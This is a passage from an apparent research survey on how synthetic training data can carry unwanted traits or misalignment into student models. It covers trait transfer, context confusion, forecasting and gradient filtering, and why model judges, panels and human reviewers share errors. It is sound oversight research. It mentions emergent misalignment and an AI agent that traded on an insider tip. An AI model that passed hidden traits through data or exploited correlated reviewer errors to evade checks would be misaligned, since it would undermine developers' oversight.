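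With a suitable $k$ between 0 and 1, the student lost the preference and still did its task about as well as before, though performance on the code task was not measured. With $k$ between about 5 and 8, students mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. At higher values, their answers became incoherent. The mentions are surprising because any $k$ above 1 pushes the weights away from the trait, which might be expected to make the student avoid the animal. The student may have kept the topic without the attitude, as the students of cat-hating teachers did.

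The evidence is narrow. Every test used animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rank-8 LoRA. The same system prompt produced the trait on every task, which is the consistency that the method needs. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that passes erratically is less dangerous because students won't reliably inherit it. This argument is less convincing for behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, which they leave for future work. STIFLE also returns a direction whether or not there is a trait. A teacher's harmless stylistic habits could be as consistent as a harmful preference, so someone still has to amplify the direction and interpret the result.

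Other methods also identify traits better from the trained student than from the data. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in a student's weights into words, which identified the trait of nearly every student they trained. Hadley and Gultepe looked for traces before training, in how an unmodified model reacted to the data. They found a weak signal for steered teachers and none for prompted ones, and doubt they would have recognised even the weak signal without knowing the answer in advance.

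### Good examples that teach a bad habit

A student can also learn something unwanted from text that any reviewer can understand. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was right in its original context but would be wrong in others. One dataset contained advice to keep and share research data, and the test questions were about app users' private data. Another described choosing animals by sex for breeding, and the test questions were about treating people equally. The third contained factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test questions were about people's physical safety.

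GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 1,000 training examples for each subject. A model judge checked them, and the researchers removed the ones it rejected, generally fewer than 1%. They then fine-tuned four small open models. The table shows how often another model judged their answers misaligned, as a range across the four models.

| Subject of the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
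| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The damage was mostly confined to the matching subject, and scores on general alignment tests barely changed. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have approved the students. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the privacy dataset did not reliably help. Fifty good examples about users' privacy returned the rate to roughly its starting level, but the developer would have to know which subject needed them.

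These rates are not typical of ordinary training, because the same model wrote the training examples and test questions in pairs, so the two were unusually similar, and each dataset trained a single habit. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates but did not remove the effect. Bakman and colleagues also found the effect with Dolly, an existing collection of instructions. They selected 391 examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Students trained on these gave more unfair answers about groups of people, for instance when choosing between job applicants, than students trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

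Unlike with the number sequences, a reviewer can see from the meaning of this data that it teaches the student to recommend keeping data. But the reviewer would also have to work out where else that habit might appear and whether it would be wrong there, which depends on what the model treats as similar. Bakman and colleagues found that the training and test questions produced similar activations before training, and that fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. When they reduced this similarity during training, misaligned answers became much less common in most cases.

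### Forecasting from the data

Developers would prefer to know how a dataset will affect a model before they train on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions to measure how well this can be predicted. Each question names a model, a dataset of 1,000 examples and a kind of misbehaviour, such as flattering users or deceiving them. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will clearly increase the misbehaviour. To get the answers, the researchers trained 17 models on 32 datasets and gave them multiple-choice tests for 16 kinds of misbehaviour.

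The reported score, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which misbehaviour increased than to a random case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that saw 100 of the examples and a description of the task scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 gave yes/no answers on an evenly balanced set, they were right 48.8% and 51.0% of the time.

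Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem up. A model searches the whole dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. Another step uses this report to score how strongly the data pushes towards the misbehaviour in question and how strongly it pushes towards any misbehaviour at all. A simple statistical model combines these scores and also takes into account how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

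This system scored 0.80 on datasets and models it had not seen, including the strongest models in the benchmark. It was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced set, which is well above chance but not accurate enough to decide whether to train. Misbehaviour increased in only about 22% of the ordinary test cases. If the system is equally accurate whether or not misbehaviour increases, it would correctly flag about 15 of every 100 cases and wrongly flag about 24, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

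The benchmark is also easier than the problem it represents. Its harmful datasets contain bad behaviour that a model can find by reading, although the researchers made some of it subtle enough to evade a safety monitor. A system that looks for corrupting patterns would find nothing in lists of numbers, and it might well approve Bakman and colleagues' good advice.

The researchers also used the forecasts to clean a sample of UltraChat, a real training dataset. On the multiple-choice tests, students trained on the cleaned sample matched or outperformed students trained on data cleaned in other ways, but results were mixed compared with deleting the same number of rows at random. In longer simulated conversations, the advantage over not filtering was within the margin of error.

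### Tracing harm back to single examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ignore what an example says and measure what it would do to the model. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the weights. The researchers compare the gradient $g(z)$ of a training example $z$ with the gradients of $n$ harmful answers $a_i$:

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sim}\big(g(z),\, g(a_i)\big)$$

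A high score means that the example pushes the model in the same direction as the harmful answers would. The first test was on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The test scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Both models were already misaligned and had produced the harmful answers themselves, so the experiment traced existing misalignment to its source rather than predicting it.

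The researchers then used the scores to filter Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 examples, before training. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers from another dataset. For comparison, a model judge removed the 20% whose text it rated least safe. The table shows how often an automated attack got the resulting student models to comply with harmful requests.

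| Student | All data | Filtered by reading | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge's filter hardly helped, while the gradient filter reduced successful attacks in all three students and mostly preserved their other abilities. The gradients came from a much smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B, so a developer may not need to recalculate them for every student. This is good evidence that harmless-looking text can weaken a model's safety, though all three students were small and more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

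The removed examples don't look like ones a reviewer would reject. They more often included arithmetic word problems, simple programming tasks, and solutions in which a program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues propose that very direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they did not test this and stress that the patterns are only suggestive. The filter needs a collection of unsafe answers for comparison, so it may miss harms that nobody thought to include.

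## How often models make the same mistakes as each other

A model usually checks synthetic data before any person does. In the HumanLLM pipeline, for example, the graduate students saw only items a second model had scored highly. Such a filter removes the faults the checking model detects, so the faults left for people to find are mostly those it shares with the teacher model.

Suppose the second judge in the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no labels is a model, and the developer discards every item on which it disagrees with the teacher. If their errors are independent, 780 items remain, of which 15 (1.9%) are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, 866 items remain, of which 58 (6.7%) are wrong. A perfect reviewer who read 200 of the remaining items would find, on average, about 4 errors in the first case and 13 in the second. Real reviewers may find fewer, because errors that two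 models share may also be hard for people to spot.

Developers also replace human reviewers with models. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common practice in which experts rate a convenience sample, researchers measure how well a model agrees with them, and the model then does all the rating. The sample can be small. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on interpreting the internals of language models, three graduate students judged 50 items for each of two tasks. The model judges passed a published test of whether a model agrees with a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. But even a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing a type of item that makes up 2% of the data.

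Replacing human validators with a model can also change which items are kept. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studies tests made of sentence pairs that differ in one small respect, such as grammaticality, and finds that the tests become easier for models when a model validates the pairs. A likely reason is that the validating model rejects items that other models would also get wrong.

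### More accurate models share more mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

On Helm, a leaderboard with answers from 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of the excess comes from questions with one especially plausible wrong option. Those questions are still a problem for developers, because a model used as a filter is likely to pass a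 false answer that most models choose.

The overlap was greater between more accurate models. According to the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time when both are wrong, and the figure rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. The researchers knew of no public link between one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, but the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a developer would gain little from using both.

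Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in another way. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would do so. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 65.3%. If the two models agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42.

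Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. On both question sets, CAPA, their measure of similarity, rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so question difficulty explained little of the rise.

A faulty answer key could also make models appear to share mistakes, since the best models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. However, the models were small, and a faulty key matters more for models that get nearly everything else right.

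Shared mistakes distort the scores that one model gives another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models generally scored too high. Suppose a judge is right on 90 of 100 questions, a teacher is right on 80, and both are right on 78. Both are then wrong on 8. If they give the same wrong answer to 5 of those, the judge would score the teacher at 83%, above its true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 72 and wrong on 2, so the teacher would score at most 74%, which is too low.

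The distortion can reverse a ranking. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy.

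The same paper suggests that overlap also matters for training. When small models labelled data for larger ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes had overlapped less with the small models' mistakes. The correlation between overlap and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

### Nine judges with the weight of two

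Some developers take a majority vote among a panel of models, hoping that the models' mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the collection used in the shortcut experiment. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as the reference. The models differed from the reference on 28% to 36% of the pairs. These rates are high partly because the sample contained equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement.

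For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, φ, which is the quantity written ρ in the formula for false agreement. The average was 0.391. To see what this means for a panel, score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose that every judge's score has variance $\sigma^2$. The average score of $n$ judges then has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\varphi\sigma^2\Big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1+(n-1)\varphi\Big]$$

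The first term in the brackets comes from the judges' separate variances, and the second from the correlations between them. For $m$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally variable:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding more judges with the same average correlation, φ, could never raise the number of effective votes above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Five of the judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on average.

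Kohli also simulated how accurate the vote would have been if the judges had erred independently, with each keeping its own error rates, including higher ones on items people disagreed about. The table shows the results for MultiNLI and three other datasets.

| | MultiNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Effective votes, ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 | – |
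| Accuracy of the panel's vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MultiNLI, the nine models' vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than predicted. All nine chose the same label for 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) differed from the reference. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous labels would have been expected to differ.

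The human figures look much better, but they aren't directly comparable with the models'. According to a footnote, they come from drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled human labels, so the 5.79 is out of ten votes, while the models' 2.18 is out of nine. The 5.79 implies an average correlation of about 0.08, at which nine people would provide about 5.5 effective votes. The simulated panel's members also change from item to item, so it can't show whether particular people share habits that lead them to the same errors.

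More seriously, the same people supplied the reference labels. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, but most people can never be wrong on the same item, because the answer most of them chose counts as correct. If a misleading sentence fooled 80 of the 100 people, those 80 would be marked right, and nine models that read it correctly would all be marked wrong. The test may therefore understate how correlated people's errors are.

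Some of the models' shared errors are also debatable, since on average 35% of the people chose the panel's label for those 51 items. But the models had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, whose answers don't depend on a vote. The evidence that models share mistakes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people share fewer.

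*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This comparison is limited because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Forecasting errors also overlap whenever something unlikely happens, because everyone who gave it low odds is wrong.

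### Mistakes that every model makes

An average correlation between pairs of judges doesn't show how often all the judges on a panel are wrong on the same item. Suppose three judges each mislabel 100 of 1,000 yes/no items, and every pair shares 40 mistakes. If all three pairs share the same 40, all three judges are wrong on those 40 items. If each pair shares a different 40, the three judges are never all wrong on the same item.

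If a developer sends every split vote to an expert, the expert receives 180 items in both cases. In the first case, the 40 unanimous errors stay in the data, while in the second the expert sees every error. The developer couldn't determine which case applied from the judges' error rates and correlations, because they are identical in both.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and tests it on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.1% estimated from correlations between pairs of models. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and some may have faulty answer keys, but the result suggests that newer models still share weaknesses.

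Question format also affected how often every model failed. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the options from 79 questions in the same collection, and every model failed the same 10. With only four options, at least one model in a large panel will nearly always guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide a gap in knowledge that the models share. When all the models fail an open-ended question, though, they may give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would alert a developer.

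### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Contradictions can reveal some unanimous errors without labels, as the earlier pair of claims about 61 and 72 showed. Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to pairs drawn from 15 open models, using four of their five datasets.

When two models accept the same false claim, each has either accepted both claims in the pair or accepted the false one and rejected the true one. The table shows what someone who doesn't know which claim is true can learn from the answers.

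| | Second model accepts both claims | Second model accepts only the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| **First model accepts both claims** | Shared error proved | Hidden |
| **First model accepts only the false claim** | Hidden | Hidden |

When only one model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers must be wrong, but the claim that both models accept could still be true.

The check at first seemed to work well on the models' text answers, proving 71% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. But the models answered yes too readily, so they often contradicted themselves. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this, the share fell to 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of it false.

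A model that answers consistently produces fewer contradictions. The researchers also tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained to judge a claim from a model's internal activations. Because they had trained each probe on both claims in a pair, the probes rarely contradicted themselves, and on some datasets the check detected as little as 5% of their false agreement. Finding few contradictions is therefore weak evidence that two checkers share few mistakes.

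The check also requires that exactly one of the two claims is true. "The jacket is red" and "the jacket is blue" would not work for a red and blue jacket, because two models could correctly accept both. This requirement limits the check's use on synthetic data, where another model would probably write the opposite claims.

The probes' confidence can also help a developer decide which agreed claims to send to people. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. About 23% of the claims in the least certain tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the agreed claims. Reviewers who read that tenth would therefore find more than twice as many errors as they would in the same number of agreed claims chosen at random. They would still miss errors that both probes accepted confidently, and the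 method needs access to the models' internal activations.

### The value of mixing model families

Developers often choose a checker from a different company than the teacher, expecting it to make different mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of probes, using two model families instead of one lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell. The probes read the models' internal activations, and the effect on text answers might be different.

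The benefit was small because lowering the correlation doesn't reduce the overlap that comes from chance. Among the families with more than one model, switching to a second family cut the overlap due to correlation from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the overlap due to chance rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. False agreement varied far more between pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

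In Kohli's panel, too, it made little difference whether two models came from the same company. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

SynthAVE seems to make a better case for mixed panels. Scarinci and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 among their 21 judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was still right on 95.2% of the items, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%, so adding models helped more than adding prompts. But the experiment used only one model from each company, so it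 can't show whether models from different companies work better together than different models from the same company.

The panel's lead over the best judge is also uncertain. The researchers accepted 88.9% of the reference labels without reading them because the panel's vote matched the teacher's label. On those items, the panel was always scored as correct, and a judge that correctly disagreed was marked wrong. The expert audit implies that about 268 of the accepted labels were wrong. Counting these as panel errors lowers its accuracy to about 93.1%. The best single judge would match that if it had been right on about three-quarters of the 268. That is possible but hard to achieve, so the panel was probably better, though by less than the three points reported.

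Votes have been less accurate than the best single judge in tests where the reference labels don't depend on the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer often lost the vote. Chen tested all 455 possible panels of three from a set of 15 models. Voting was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member on a difficult set of questions, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

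These comparisons somewhat disadvantage panels because researchers used the correct answers to identify the best model. A developer without labels might pick an average one. Kohli's panel beat the average of its members by about 4.5 percentage points on MultiNLI. The SynthAVE panel beat its members' average by about 7 points, though the same reservation about the labels applies.

Mixing models helps most clearly when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared votes by three different models of similar accuracy with votes on three answers from the best model. On the difficult questions, the mixed panels were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 in the mixed panels, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On mathematics, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to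 chance.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is easy, but the model can give the same wrong answer each time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Current models make fewer errors on such questions, so this error rate is dated. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall, which shows that a model's consistency is a poor guide to whether it is right.

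A mixed panel could still save reviewers time by letting them skip items on which every judge agrees, but whether that is safe depends on the task. In SynthAVE, all 21 judges agreed on about 36% of the items, and the expert found no errors in a sample of 100 of these where the judges also matched the teacher's label. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 3% of such labels could still be wrong. Kohli's unanimous votes were wrong about 9% of the time, though people also agreed less on those sentence pairs.

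## How often people make the same mistakes as models

Adding models to a panel does little to catch mistakes that all of them make, so the case for human review depends largely on people making different ones. There is good reason to expect this, since people err because they are tired, rushed, or still thinking about a recent case, while a model may change its answer because the same facts appear in a different order. But models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so they can absorb popular misconceptions and the reasoning shortcuts behind them.

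In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) discuss whether doctors and the language models they use for a second opinion should be expected to make the same mistakes or different ones. They point out that errors with different causes can still affect the same patients. They also cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and one explanation is that some inputs are hard for any program. The only way to find out whether people and models fail together is to test them on the same items.

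### People and Sonnet on 3,957 items

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and which statements about a culture were true. Many of the answers resemble labels that a teacher model might produce, although none of the tasks was a check on synthetic training data.

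Three people answered each item without help, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered it five times. The researchers used the most common answer from the people and from the model.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People and the model were both wrong on about 870 items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0% of the items, or about 515. The table gives an error correlation, φ, of 0.39. Shi and colleagues report 0.41 for the 3,163 items they set aside for testing, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. People therefore share fewer mistakes with a model than another model does, but many more than would be expected by chance.

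When people check a teacher model's output, the important figure is their accuracy on the items the model got wrong. People were right on 62.5% of all items but only 36.7% of those Sonnet got wrong. A developer who measured reviewers' accuracy on ordinary items and expected the same accuracy on the model's errors would predict 1.7 times as many corrections as people made.

Gemini was a worse source of corrections for Sonnet than people were. Its accuracy on the test items was about the same as theirs (64.9% for Gemini, 64.6% for people), but it was right on only about 24% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 37% for people.

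Some of the human corrections may be luck. Someone answering yes/no questions by tossing a coin would correct half of a model's errors, and their errors would have zero correlation with the model's. But some patterns are too lopsided to be luck. In one group of messages, an AI agent that had traded on an insider tip reported to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, and the reverse happened only twice.

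Faulty reference labels push the figures the other way, as they do in comparisons between models. The researchers required labels to be at least 90% accurate, and describe one robot task whose label is debatable. If people and models had both answered 5% of the items correctly but been marked wrong because of faulty labels, correcting those labels would lower the correlation from 0.39 to about 0.34, so label errors on that scale would not explain the overlap.

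The 12.7% figure does not apply to ordinary training data. The researchers reviewed more than forty datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. If a teacher model is right on 97% of its items, people can correct at most 3% of them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller contribution from people. It compared lay raters with GPT-5-mini on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to long stories. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items. The paper's figures imply that both were wrong on about 22% of the items, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3. People added little despite the low correlation because they were 19 percentage points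 less accurate than the model.

### Where the overlap is high

An average can hide large differences between tasks. Shi and colleagues give accuracy figures for each dataset, from which we can roughly calculate how strongly people's errors correlate with Sonnet's. The table covers the six larger datasets.

| Task | People wrong | Sonnet wrong | Both wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot do this? | 15.3% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 0.56 |
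| Which statements about a culture are true? | 29.0% | 27.2% | 16.3% | 0.42 |
| Is this AI message deceptive? | 53.1% | 53.4% | 38.5% | 0.41 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 60.1% | 50.8% | 39.5% | 0.37 |
| Factual questions that need a search | 19.6% | 18.8% | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Which of two replies did the user prefer? | 53.9% | 46.6% | 29.6% | 0.18 |

The correlations for the two smallest datasets, with 58 and 106 items, are close to zero but very uncertain. The average correlation across the eight datasets, weighted by number of test items, is about 0.38, so mixing easy and hard datasets does not fully explain the overall figure.

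In the deception task, which had yes/no answers, people and Sonnet gave the same answer for about 70% of the messages, and more than half of those shared answers were wrong according to the reference labels. A developer who treated agreement as confirmation would have accepted more wrong labels than right ones.

When a question has several wrong answers, people and models may favour the same one. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 four-option exam questions for which they had records of how often students chose each option. When a model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% if it had picked at random from the three wrong options.

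The resemblance is real but modest. When the researchers scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the share fell to between 39% and 44%. Students don't always choose the most common wrong answer either. In an example from the paper, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so a student who errs picks the most common one 46% of the time. The study also starts from questions that a model got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often students and models fail on the same questions. Its largest model got only 435 questions wrong.

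People's mistakes most closely resemble those of models on questions about short everyday scenes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 models to choose between two ways of completing a description. In one scene, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder. People apparently associated stew with the stove and overlooked that it was on the table. The models made similar mistakes.

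The researchers grouped the scenes into 22 combinations of subject and question format. Across these combinations, the scores of Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. This figure cannot be compared with the 0.41 from Shi and colleagues, because averaging over many people and scenes removes most of the random variation. In another set of scenes that differed by a single word, the correlation for individual scenes was 0.40.

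The researchers tested a second group of 70 people and, later in the session, repeated some of the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to repeat their errors, and some defended them, so careless clicking does not explain the errors. Adding reviewers would not help with such questions, because if fewer than one person in a hundred sees that the stew gets colder, a larger panel will only approve the wrong answer with more confidence.

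The strongest models in the study resembled people less. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, against 71% for people, by avoiding mistakes that people often make. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make a teacher's errors more like people's, though it does seem to make models' errors more like each other's. When a reviewer checks a teacher this accurate, many disagreements will be the reviewer's mistakes.

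### Where people and models differ

People and models can also make the same kinds of mistake on different items. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red. Many people instead coloured the shape furthest to the right, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

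The researchers had a model try to write a short program that reproduced each wrong grid exactly, and it succeeded for about half of the errors. For people and all the tested models, the most common mistake was the one in this puzzle, using the wrong feature to choose a colour or position. People and models also tended to settle on rules simpler than the right one.

But people and the models mostly failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' correlations with one another were 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four "models" were the same system with different amounts of reasoning, which probably explains some of the higher correlations between models. Still, evidence that a teacher model makes human-like errors doesn't show that people will miss those errors.

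On a test with questions about images as well as text, models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people did worse on. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compares human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question and finds a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the kinds of question models got wrong most often. The human scores cover all 315 candidate questions, while the model scores cover only a later selection that excludes questions people often got wrong. This makes the exact correlation uncertain, but people and models clearly had different strengths.

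The medical evidence on whether people make the same mistakes as models is mixed. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. They also cite a study of breast X-rays in which AI struggled with the same tumours that radiologists found hard to diagnose.

The studies suggest that people and models make the same mistakes most often when an item prompts a familiar assumption or lacks the information needed to answer it. They share fewer mistakes when an item is hard because it requires a skill that only one of them has, such as counting carefully in a picture or following a long chain of deduction. Because this pattern comes from a handful of studies with different measures, a developer could use it to decide where to look first for shared mistakes, but not to predict how common they will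 be in a new dataset.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The people in all these comparisons had not seen the model's answer, but reviewers in a typical spot check see the teacher's answer from the start.

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of using a model to help people answer questions. In Top-N, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. In iterative subtask delegation (ISD), Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those for which it had high confidence and left the rest to the person.

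| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Top-N, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% right | 20.6% right |
| ISD, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% right | 21.8% right |
| Top-N, all items | 62.5% right | 61.7% right |
| ISD, all items | 62.5% right | 64.5% right |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on items the model got right but corrected far fewer of its mistakes. The figures imply that, with Top-N, the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from 0.39 to about 0.62, which is roughly the correlation between two models' errors. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would not notice that people had become little more useful than a second model.

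People often failed to choose the correct answer even when it was shown to them. On the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one case, three unaided people correctly judged a trading agent's report honest. Three others who saw Sonnet's candidates all called it deceptive, but they reported less confidence than the unaided people, so they seem to have followed the model despite doubting it.

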